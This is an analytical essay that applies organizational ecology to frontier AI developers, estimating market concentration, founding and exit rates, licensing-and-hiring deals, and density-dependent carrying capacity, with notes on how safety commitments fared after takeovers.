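# Organizational ecology and the survival of AI developers

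## What does organizational ecology study, and how does it apply to AI developers?

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that explains the make-up of an industry, or any other set of similar organizations, by the rates at which organizations appear, fail and change. It dates from a 1977 article, *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, in which Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organizations. They argued that organizations seldom manage to remake themselves, so an industry changes mostly because some organizations close and different ones open. According to *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008), researchers have since applied the approach to labour unions, newspapers, breweries, telephone companies and hotels, usually with records of a whole population over a long period.

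The companies that build the most capable AI systems can be studied in the same way. If only a few of them last, the survivors may be those that deliver dependable products and can account for their decisions, or they may be large incumbents that cannot change when they need to. In both cases, some of the ways developers look for dangers in their AI systems would be lost when the other companies closed. Organizational ecologists built their models to trace such effects, but they based them on other industries, and how much applies to AI is an open question.

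### The basic concepts in an invented industry

In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) write that the field measures how fast organizations and new kinds of organization arise, how fast they die out, and how fast existing organizations change from one kind to another. To see how these rates fit together, suppose ten courier firms serve a city, eight with vans and two with bicycles, and the city then closes its centre to vans.

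| Year | Founded | Closed | Converted | Van firms | Bicycle firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 bicycle | 1 van | | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 bicycle | 2 van, 1 bicycle | 1 van to bicycle | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 bicycle | 1 van | | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The couriers make up a population, which is a set of organizations of one kind that depend on the same resources, here the city's customers, riders and streets. Van delivery and bicycle delivery are two organizational forms within it. Hannan and Freeman thought of a form as a blueprint for turning inputs into outputs. A researcher can infer it from an organization's formal structure, from what its people actually do, or from what members and outsiders regard as the proper way to run it. Density, the number of organizations at a given time, hardly changes in this city, so counting firms alone would not show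 that anything had happened.

The failure rate is the chance per unit of time that an operating organization ceases to exist. Five firms closed over 31 firm-years (ten firms at risk in the first year, eleven in the second, ten in the third), or about 16 percent a year. The rate was 21 percent for van firms and 8 percent for bicycle firms. As Singh and Lumsden point out, no organization exists before its own founding, so the founding rate has to be a property of the population or its environment. Five new couriers opened in this city in three years, or about 1.7 a year.

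The number of bicycle firms rose by five because foundings exceeded closures by four and one van firm switched to bicycles. The gain of four came from selection, which is change in a population because some organizations fail and others start up, while the switch was adaptation, which is change because an existing organization alters itself. Organizational ecologists expect most of the change in real industries to come from selection too, and researchers can test this claim with good enough records.

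### Selection and managerial adaptation

Most organization theory before 1977 held instead that managers' decisions shape an industry. In this view, managers scan the environment for threats and opportunities, choose a strategy and adjust the organization to fit. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, listed internal adaptation versus environmental selection among six debates in the field at the time.

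Hannan and Freeman saw "no reason to presume" that adjustment explains most of the variety among organizations, though they did not deny that leaders make strategies or that organizations sometimes adjust. *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique* (Dollimore, 2013) quotes the passage. Hannan and Freeman observed that failing churches do not turn into shops, and firms do not turn into churches. Sunk investment, internal politics and outside expectations hold an organization to its original pattern, and they later built these pressures into a theory of structural inertia.

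The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that this sort of selection only happens to small organizations, which matter little, while large ones rarely die. This is the most important criticism for AI, because the developers are few and some are enormous. *Organizational Ecology* (Carroll 1984) replied that only 53.6 percent of the companies on the 1955 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American industrial firms, were still there in the same form in 1975. American car making, which Perrow had cited as an industry of three similar giants, had more than 200 firms in 1910 by one count. Of 516 colleges founded in sixteen American states up to 1927, 412 had died.

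The Fortune 500 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In Hannan and Freeman's breakdown of the 232 missing companies, 122 had merged, 109 had merely dropped off the list, and one had gone into liquidation. So large firms lost their independence or their rank fairly often over those twenty years, but they hardly ever closed. If the largest AI developers behave like the largest industrial firms, they will be taken over or decline relative to other firms more often than they go bankrupt, and a researcher who looks only for bankruptcies will miss most of these changes.

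Population ecology predicts deaths relative to births for a kind of organization. Carroll also warned that this has very little to do with any individual organization's chances of survival. We could at best use it to predict which kind of AI developer is likely to become more common, but not whether a particular company will be around in 2030.

### How much biology the theory needs

Organizational ecologists borrow from population biology the study of whole populations, the mathematics of birth and death rates, and the idea that organizations compete for limited resources. Singh and Lumsden claimed only that, under specific conditions, organizational populations change in ways that parallel biological ones, so biologists' models are worth trying. They complained that critics often mistake this for an attempt to explain organizations with biological theory or metaphor.

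Ecologists acknowledge that the analogy between organizations and organisms fails in several ways. An organization can change its form during its life and could in principle last forever. It can grow almost without limit, so a form may spread because one firm expands rather than because many firms copy it. People move between organizations, whereas cells do not move between animals. Ecologists have also dropped the older sociological idea that evolution means progress. In Carroll's account, evolution means only change over time, and the survivors need not be better than the failures by any standard except survival. If the AI industry does lose most of its developers, the theory gives no reason to expect the survivors to be the ones that are careful about safety.

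Inheritance is the most contested point. The philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued in 2009 that organizational ecology is not Darwinian at all. It defines a population as a set of organizations that share a form, so anything truly new falls outside the population, and the population never evolves. Dollimore accepts this criticism of the definition and agrees that the theory doesn't explain how successful solutions pass from one organization to the next. But she calls the theory incomplete Darwinism and thinks an account of how knowledge spreads could fill the gap.

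The dispute over Darwinism can be set aside when counting foundings and failures, because a failure rate means the same thing either way. It matters more for safety practice. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and people who move like this presumably bring methods and habits with them. A developer's way of testing its models could therefore remain in use after the developer closes, and a count of closures would not show this.

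### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. This excludes companies that only build products on other firms' models. The definition doesn't specify how close to the highest level a model must be or what counts as one organization, and both choices affect the numbers considerably.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) lists fifteen major frontier laboratories as of March 2026. Two of them, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, are known for image generation, and a third, AMI Labs, had not yet released a model. Excluding these three leaves twelve. Three of the twelve, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and Alibaba's Qwen team, are research arms of larger technology companies, so a count of only stand-alone developers would be nine. The paper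 describes six of the twelve (Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax) as developers of open models, often called open-weight because anyone can download the trained parameters. Excluding those six from the twelve would leave six.

The count can also rise from twelve to sixteen by adding Baidu, 01.AI, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, which appear in the paper's discussion of Chinese developers but not in its list. The United Arab Emirates has supported its own models, Falcon and Jais, and Saudi Arabia has set up a state-funded developer called HUMAIN. Whether these belong in the count depends on how close to the frontier a model must be.

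Haveman and David describe a population as organizations that depend on the same material and cultural environment, though this test doesn't settle every case. A parent company's research arm competes with independent developers for chips, researchers and customers, which is a reason to include it. But it lives on its parent's revenue, and the parent can stop training frontier models and carry on with its other business. A state-backed developer may survive for years without many customers. Both kinds of organization add to the competition other developers face, but their own chances of survival depend on support from a parent company or a state. It is probably sensible to include any of them whose models are near the frontier and to record their exits separately from those of independent companies.

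Makers of disk arrays, storage systems that combine many disk drives, followed a similar pattern. Haveman and David report that most of these firms came from other industries and kept their main identity there. Even as their number grew, "disk-array maker" did not become an established kind of organization. Google, Meta and Alibaba likewise had identities long before they trained frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The AI population is therefore a mixture and may not behave like a population of breweries.

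Founding dates are also hard to determine. Singh and Lumsden note that researchers usually use either the date of formal incorporation or the date operations began. OpenAI dates from 2015 but released its first GPT model in June 2018, and Anthropic dates from 2021 but released Claude in March 2023, so the choice of rule changes the years in which a wave of foundings appears. Mergers are also hard to classify. In April 2023 Google merged two of its laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Researchers who treat each laboratory as an organization would record two endings and one founding, while those who study whole companies would record only a reorganization within Google. Hannan and Freeman observed that what looks like selection at one level often looks like adaptation at the level above, and that researchers can distinguish the two only after choosing a unit.

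### Safety practice and the missing estimates

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and limit dangers from its models, including testing, release rules, security and outside review. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model and what it found. An outside evaluation is testing done by people who do not work for the developer, such as staff at a government institute or a nonprofit.

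The courier example applies to AI developers too. Suppose safety frameworks became stricter on average over five years. Developers might have tightened their rules, or those with lax rules might have left the industry, and the average among those still operating could look the same either way. The difference matters for policy because an improvement that came from exits is little evidence of whether any developer can be persuaded to improve.

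No one has estimated an ecological model of frontier developers, so there are no measured effects of density, age or size on their failure rates. Estimating one would be difficult, in large part because there are so few developers. Observing twelve developers for three years gives at most 36 developer-years of data. If one of them failed in that time, the estimated failure rate would be just under 3 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from below 0.1 percent to roughly 15 percent. These data could not distinguish an industry where failure is very rare from one where it is very common, let alone show which features of a developer help it survive.

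### "Punctuated equilibria" in AI

The paper by Baciak and colleagues comes closer to an evolutionary account of AI developers than most writing on the industry. Its title uses a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change broken by short bursts of change. The authors divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras. They date the current era from the invention of the transformer architecture in 2017 and divide it into four epochs. They treat laboratories as "organisms" that compete for capital, computing power, talent and data, and settle into niches such as open or closed models and consumer or business customers.

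This is useful as a taxonomy because it sets out who the competitors are and how they differ. The mathematics, however, describes AI systems, not the organizations that make them. The authors score a system's "institutional fitness" as a weighted sum of capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, with weights that vary by setting. In their formula, capability rises with model size while trust and affordability fall, so beyond some size a bigger model scores worse. They put the best size at about 140 billion parameters for a Silicon Valley start-up and 45 billion for a regulated European institution. But they wrote the decline in trust into the formula, and they leave full calibration against data to later work. We also can't infer from a model's fitness in this sense whether its developer will survive, because a developer can retire one model and release another.

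The paper also does not estimate a founding rate or a failure rate. Its table lists only laboratories that still existed in March 2026, so it can't show how often laboratories fail. The paper says that the creation of frontier laboratories is accelerating, and cites a cluster of six that formed between 2021 and 2023. Only two laboratories in the table were founded later, Black Forest Labs in 2024 and AMI Labs in 2026, which looks more like a burst than an acceleration. The paper acknowledges that technological evolution involves deliberate design, and that other theories might explain the developments of early 2026 equally well. It does not test whether the industry has changed mainly because new developers replaced old ones or because existing developers changed course.

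## Is the AI industry consolidating, and how do developers leave it?

An industry consolidates when fewer organizations come to hold a larger share of it. To check whether this is happening among AI developers, we need to measure each developer's share and record which developers have entered and left. Measures of share differ so widely that the industry looks like twenty equal competitors by one and like two by another.

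### How the index works

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They take each supplier's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose four suppliers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The squares of those percentages are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index, their sum, is 3,000. If the two smallest suppliers merged, it would rise to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers, here 3.3. Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have treated a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal-sized suppliers.

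### Models, usage and countries

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain as of July 2026. The results for developers depend on the proxy used for market share.

| Basis for the shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider | about 1,150 | 9 |
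| Cloud computing revenue, by company | 1,410 | 7 |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by developer's country | about 5,540 | 2 |

The figure of 490 weights every release equally, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as the latest Claude or GPT. A developer that releases ten variants of one model gets ten times the share of a developer that releases one. The index shows no trend since 2022, staying near 500, but it mostly shows that many organizations can still train a large model, not that many have customers.

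The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one account. It excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy from a developer or cloud provider. OpenRouter's main attraction is easy switching between models, so its customers probably spread their use more widely than other buyers do. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of its activity in July 2026, although no specialized Chinese developer was known to earn at least $1 billion a year. Heavy use can bring a developer little revenue, because other companies can host its open-weight models and cheap models can earn little for the text they process.

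The country figure is the weakest, because it rests on only 23 models released up to July 2026. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040. This is still more than twice the US threshold and well above the 2,977 that Akimitsu reports for 2023. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete with one another as well as with American companies, so the higher index doesn't show that competition has weakened. It does mean that two governments have authority over the developers of about nine in ten frontier models.

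Akimitsu argues that people should worry about concentration among AI developers' suppliers rather than among the developers. One company, TSMC, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, which gives a concentration index of 8,100. One company sells about 86 percent of the chips, and one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. This also matters for organizational ecology, because simple failure-rate models assume that failures are independent, and many developers would be in trouble at once if one of these suppliers stopped delivering.

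### Revenue

The market looks very different when measured by sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at about $65 billion and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion. If these two companies were the whole market, Anthropic would hold 62 percent and OpenAI 38 percent, for an index of about 5,280.

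The index for two companies can never fall below 5,000, however they divide the market, so the result is not very informative until the other developers are added. The best public estimates for the smaller ones come from AIMultiple, which put xAI at $500 million, Mistral at $400 million and Cohere at $240 million. These figures are old, probably from late 2025, but adding them only lowers the index to about 5,170. Every other dedicated model developer was below $1 billion a year when last reported (You and Bye). The table shows how much the index would fall under more generous assumptions.

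| Assumed market | HHI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic ($65 billion) and OpenAI ($40 billion) alone | 5,280 |
| The same, plus ten developers with $1 billion each | 4,410 |
| The same twelve, plus Google with an invented $40 billion | 3,100 |
| All generative AI, at $175 billion, with the rest split among tiny firms | 1,900 |
| All generative AI, at $200 billion, with the rest split among tiny firms | 1,460 |

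The largest gap in these figures is Google's revenue from its Gemini models, which it does not report separately. But the index for three suppliers cannot be lower than 3,333, so no figure for Google would make this market unconcentrated as long as the others stay small. The last two rows are close to or below the threshold, but they use estimates for the whole generative AI industry, which presumably include companies that only build products on other firms' models. They are also calculated as if no company outside the top two had a large share. If Google alone earned the remaining $70 billion in the fourth row, the index would be 3,500.

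SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also reports figures that are hard to use. Its AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, this includes revenue from computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) adds that $538 million came from advertising, and that SpaceX gave new cloud agreements as a main reason for the growth. Treating the whole segment's revenue as sales of Grok, xAI's model, would overstate xAI's market share by including lease payments from Anthropic, a competitor.

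The two leaders' reported revenue figures are also less comparable than they look. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price while OpenAI books only its cut, which makes Anthropic look larger. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12, then adding the two (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). One strong month therefore raises the run rate quickly. It reached $81 billion at the end of October.

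Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a figure of about $50 billion, unchanged since the end of September. The third-quarter revenue of $10 billion reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* fits the lower figure better. The two-company index is again 5,280 using $81 billion and $50 billion, and would be about 5,030 using $70 billion for OpenAI.

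The two-company index fell because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and then overtook it. According to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, OpenAI had a run rate of $5 billion and Anthropic $1 billion at the start of 2025, and by that summer they had $13 billion and $5 billion. The index fell from about 7,220 to 5,990 over that period, and later to 5,280. Such a fall would normally count as a market becoming less concentrated, but both companies were also pulling away from the smaller developers. In AIMultiple's figures, xAI, Mistral and Cohere together had about 5 percent of the five companies' revenue, and even if each had reached $1 billion by August 2026, their combined share would have been less than 3 percent.

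I think revenue is the best of these measures for questions about survival, because developers pay for chips and staff out of it or borrow against it. It is still a poor measure of safety from failure, because a company that has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars could get into trouble merely because its growth slowed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of quarterly revenue and has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. It also had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit. OpenAI's latest quarter came in nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

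Two other measures, test results and share of computing power, fall between these extremes. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, calls the frontier "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with different leaders on different rankings. Benaich invests in AI companies, but the judgement is about test results that others can check. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's laboratories and Meta's together probably used less than half. So computing power existed outside the leading developers, though a newcomer would have needed money to rent it.

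### Foundings since 2010

The HHI measures concentration at one point in time, so it would not change if every developer closed and new ones of the same size replaced them. Organizational ecologists need founding and exit dates, which the table gives for 23 well-known organizations that were set up to train large general-purpose models or later began training them. The table excludes research arms such as Google Brain and Alibaba's Qwen team.

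| Year | Founded | Founders who came from a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | |
| 2015 | OpenAI | |
| 2017 | AI21 Labs | |
| 2019 | Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Zhipu AI | Cohere (Google) |
| 2021 | Anthropic, Character.AI, MiniMax | Anthropic (OpenAI), Character.AI (Google) |
| 2022 | Inflection, Adept | Inflection (DeepMind), Adept (OpenAI and Google) |
| 2023 | xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, 01.AI, Baichuan, StepFun | xAI (OpenAI and DeepMind), Mistral (DeepMind and Meta) |
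| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, Reflection AI | Safe Superintelligence (OpenAI), Reflection AI (DeepMind) |
| 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab, HUMAIN | Thinking Machines Lab (OpenAI) |
| 2026 | AMI Labs | AMI Labs (Meta) |

More than half of the 23 developers on the list were founded from 2021 to 2023, and foundings have been much rarer since. The next section, on density, discusses whether the large number of developers in 2023 itself discouraged later founders. The list is made up of developers people remember and omits start-ups that ran out of money before they released anything, so any failure rate based on it will be too low.

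Eleven of the 23 had founders who came from an already leading developer. This was still happening in 2026, when two of the original technical leads of Google's Gemini left to start a company, according to *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a profile in the Chinese business publication TMTPost. In other industries too, people who work at established firms often leave to start new ones.

Most of the start-ups founded since 2024 intend to develop frontier models but have not done so. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in 2025, one of the largest such rounds ever. That would have covered about ten days of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, which totaled $17.5 billion. Newcomers may find cheaper methods, as DeepSeek did, but they can't expect to match the leaders' spending.

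### Closure and takeover

I know of no case in which one of these 23 organizations went bankrupt and shut down. The closest case is BigScience, a research collaboration of more than a thousand volunteers that the company Hugging Face coordinated. It trained BLOOM, an open model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, released it in July 2022 and then broke up, as its organizers had planned. The planned breakup makes BigScience a poor example of failure, but it is some evidence that an organization can get near the frontier once and lack the means to stay there.

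Ordinary takeovers are also uncommon. The most important was Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports. DeepMind kept its name and leaders for years, merged with Google Brain in 2023 and is still one of the strongest laboratories in the world. In 2023 the data company Databricks paid $1.3 billion for MosaicML, which trained mid-sized open models and was probably never close enough to the frontier to count as a frontier developer. SpaceX's purchase of the coding company Cursor in 2026 is a similar borderline case, since Cursor built its business largely on other companies' models. TMTPost reports that data from Cursor then went into training Grok 4.5.

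### Licensing-and-hiring deals

In 2024 three start-ups left the frontier through licensing-and-hiring deals. In such a deal, a large company pays a start-up for the right to use its technology and hires its key staff, but does not buy the company, which stays open.

Inflection was the first. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it released a model it described as close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Suleyman, along with chief scientist Karén Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it for a licence. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses. Suleyman's group at Microsoft later trained its own models and released one, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025.

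Adept, which was building models to operate ordinary software, followed in June 2024. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and about two thirds of the staff, and licensed its technology. The remaining company said it would stop building its own general models, which would have required it to keep raising money. Luan's team became the core of a new Amazon laboratory for AI agents.

Character.AI, a chatbot company, made the largest of the three deals that August. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion and rehired the two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees. Character.AI kept its product and its millions of users, but it stopped training large models from scratch and built on open ones instead. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

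These deals are hard to classify because investors, researchers and the organizations themselves fared very differently. Investors got their money back or made a profit. The researchers kept working on the same problems with far more computing power. The organizations still existed legally, but none of them continued as a frontier developer. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger despite its legal form, though it allowed it. An ecologist would count all three organizations as having left the population, because they no longer do what made them members of it.

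### Withdrawal from frontier training

A developer can also stop on its own. The Chinese start-up 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, had a model among the top ten on a popular public ranking in October 2024. In January 2025 Lee said the company would no longer train the very largest models, because only big technology companies could justify the cost. It moved part of its team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba and soon built its business around DeepSeek's open models. Baichuan, another member of the 2023 group, narrowed its work to medicine in 2025 and built a medical model on top of one of Alibaba's.

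Open-weight models probably make it easier for developers to quit frontier training. A brewery that stops brewing has nothing left to sell under its own name, but 01.AI could replace its own model with a free one of similar quality and keep its customers. If this is right, developers could quit frontier training often, with few going bankrupt.

### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, went through two mergers in less than a year. In March 2025 it combined with X, the social network Musk also owned, and in February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over the combined business (Parekh, 2026, *'The Fix Is In' in AI*). The first merger was not an exit, because the combined company was still mainly an AI developer. The second made xAI one division of a group that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

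A stock-market listing is a way for a developer to raise money while keeping control, not an exit. SpaceX and Anthropic both chose it in 2026, and OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. SpaceX sold its shares in June 2026, raising $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in the end, the largest listing on record at the time, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

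The group may soon change again. Musk said in October that SpaceX and Tesla, his electric-car company, had formed committees of independent directors to discuss a merger. In the companies' filings, SpaceX's committee was to evaluate a combination, while Tesla's was to explore "deepening" the relationship, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. A deal would need the approval of holders of a majority of all Tesla shares, so unvoted shares would count against it. Musk controls only about 20 percent of the votes at Tesla, compared with about 84 percent at SpaceX. As of 24 November the companies had settled neither an exchange ratio nor a date for a vote, according to The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026). A merger would put xAI's models inside a $3.5 trillion conglomerate, but it would not count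 as a second exit for xAI, which had already lost its independence.

Unlike Inflection or Adept, xAI went on training frontier models after its exit, with the same owner in charge. But its business now depends less on Grok's success, because SpaceX can rent its data centres to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX could one day give up frontier training and still have a large AI business. Outsiders might not notice for some time, because the segment's revenue could keep rising.

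### How the failure count changes

Of the twelve developers founded between 2021 and 2023, six had left the population of independent frontier developers by the end of February 2026. Anthropic, MiniMax, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun remained. All twelve developers together account for about 35 developer-years, counted from each one's founding until its exit or the end of February 2026.

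| What counts as failure | Failures | Failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Closure only | 0 | 0% |
| Closure or withdrawal (01.AI, Baichuan) | 2 | 6% |
| The same, plus licensing-and-hiring deals (Inflection, Adept, Character.AI) | 5 | 14% |
| The same, plus merger into a larger group (xAI) | 6 | 17% |

Treating the three deals as failures instead of successes raises the annual failure rate from 6 to 14 percent. At 6 percent, about three quarters of a group of developers would still be independent after five years, compared with about half at 14 percent. There are so few failures that chance could produce either rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 percent for two failures and from about 5 to 33 percent for five.

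The right row depends on the purpose. An investor would use the second, since the deals returned money to shareholders. The last row is better for counting the independent organizations that make decisions about frontier models. Neither row is much use for measuring the supply of skilled people, because most of the staff of Inflection and Adept moved to another developer.

All three deals took place within five months of 2024, which a rate averaged over five years hides. They may have been a single wave, in which start-ups that had raised money in the excitement of 2022 and 2023 discovered what the next generation of models would cost. If so, it would be a mistake to expect the survivors to leave at 14 percent a year.

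### Safety staff and commitments after an exit

Public records contain much more about where founders went than about where safety staff went. Promises are easier to track, and DeepMind's have the longest record. When Google bought DeepMind, the founders said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for more independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance.

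DeepMind's safety research survived and grew after the takeover, while the special conditions of the sale faded. The laboratory published a safety framework in May 2024, ten years after the takeover, and employs one of the larger groups of safety researchers in the industry. This is a single case, but the same outcome is plausible elsewhere because a parent company has its own uses for people who can test models and few reasons to keep terms that limit what it can sell.

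Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023. In May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft, it also signed the commitments at the Seoul AI summit, which required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks in December 2025, including Microsoft and Amazon but not Inflection. Inflection was still bound by its commitments but no longer trained frontier models, and the staff who had trained them now worked under Microsoft's rules.

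At Character.AI, the deal made it less clear who was responsible. From October 2024, parents sued the company, Google and the two founders over harm to teenagers who had used Character.AI's chatbots. Google replied that it was a separate company and had never designed or managed the product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how much responsibility a company takes on through a licensing-and-hiring deal. Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats two months earlier, which suggests that it could still tighten its rules without its founders.

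The evidence on xAI is recent and thin. The company published a safety framework in August 2025, six months before SpaceX took it over in February 2026. That month, The Verge quoted former employees who said that xAI neglected safety and that little remained of its safety organization. If they were right, the decline came before the merger and SpaceX did not cause it. A researcher comparing xAI's safety practice before and after the takeover would therefore also need to know what it was a year earlier.

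## How many frontier developers can the industry support?

At the end of 2023, seventeen well-known independent organizations were training frontier models or planning to. By late 2026, six of them had left and five new ones had opened, so at most sixteen remained. The industry may have room for about that many, or the steady total could be a coincidence and the number could fall much further as training costs rise. Ecologists and economists have different explanations for such totals, which imply very different numbers of survivors.

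### Density dependence

Ecologists start from the number of organizations itself. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, argued that people who start a new kind of organization have to justify its design as well as its purpose, and that few outsiders know how to run one. Each additional organization makes the form more familiar and trains people who could start another. Later, money, staff and customers run short, investors become wary of a crowded market, and existing organizations resist newcomers. The founding rate should therefore rise with density at first and then fall:

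founding rate = c × Nᵅ × exp(βN²), with α above zero and β below zero

Here N is density, exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x, and c covers everything else, such as the state of the economy. Failure rates should follow the opposite path, falling while the form gains acceptance and rising once competition dominates:

failure rate = k × exp(θ₁N + θ₂N²), with θ₁ below zero and θ₂ above zero

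Suppose θ₁ is −0.10, θ₂ is 0.0025 and k is 20 percent a year. These are invented values.

| Developers (N) | Multiplier | Failure rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 7% |
| 30 | 0.47 | 9% |
| 40 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 50 | 3.49 | 70% |

The industry stops growing when foundings equal failures, which is not necessarily at 20 developers, where failure is least likely. If an industry of N developers has 0.8 × √N × exp(−0.001N²) foundings a year, one with 20 developers gains 2.4 a year and loses 1.5, so it grows. One with 30 gains 1.8 and loses 2.8, so it shrinks. Foundings and failures balance at about 26 developers, which ecologists would call the industry's carrying capacity.

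Hannan and Freeman tested the founding equation on American labour unions. They compiled histories of 633 national unions, of which 479 were new foundings between 1836 and 1985 rather than mergers or breakaways. In the best-fitting models, foundings rose and then fell as density grew, as expected. The number of unions levelled off about 40 years before membership began to grow explosively, and it stayed within a narrow range from 1910 to 1985. By analogy, AI revenue could grow several-fold without making room for more developers.

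The best-documented estimates for failure come from American car making. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2002), in *The Evolution of Organizational Niches*, followed 2,197 carmakers from 1885 to 1981 and recorded 2,051 exits. Failure depended on density as the theory predicts. Firms that entered a crowded industry were also more likely to fail throughout their lives. By the published coefficient, each additional 100 competitors at entry raised a firm's failure rate by about a fifth.

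According to the encyclopedia article *Organizations, Demography of*, researchers have found the same pattern in many populations. But Singh and Lumsden note that studies of early telephone companies found competition at every density, with no initial benefit from growing numbers.

AI foundings roughly follow the curve. There were eight independent developers at the end of 2021, ten a year later and seventeen at the end of 2023. Foundings peaked at seven in 2023 and have been rare since. Crowding may well have deterred later founders. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, probably did more to make this form of organization familiar than the eight or ten developers then operating. Training costs also rose sharply over the same years. Hannan and Freeman included a separate effect for the previous year's foundings, because a large wave can use up the available organizers and money,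 and the seven foundings of 2023 could have done that too. Crowding, higher training costs and the 2023 wave would all reduce later foundings, so we can't separate their effects from the dates alone.

There is no sign yet that entering a crowded industry hurt the 2023 group. Three of its seven members have left, compared with three of the five developers founded in 2021 and 2022, though those five have had more time to fail.

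Five of the seven developers founded in 2023 were Chinese. Dobrev and colleagues cite earlier work on cars which found that familiarity spread across national borders while competition stayed more local. If AI is similar, an American success can encourage founders in Beijing or Paris who then compete mainly for domestic customers and money. National funding would strengthen this effect, because a government that wants its own developer supplies resources that foreign rivals can't take. The world could then support more developers than a single open market would, though government funding can't ensure that they stay near the frontier.

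### Generalists and specialists

The density equations treat all organizations as alike, but two developers compete less if they depend on different customers. An organization's niche is the range of resources it uses, which is wide for a generalist and narrow for a specialist.

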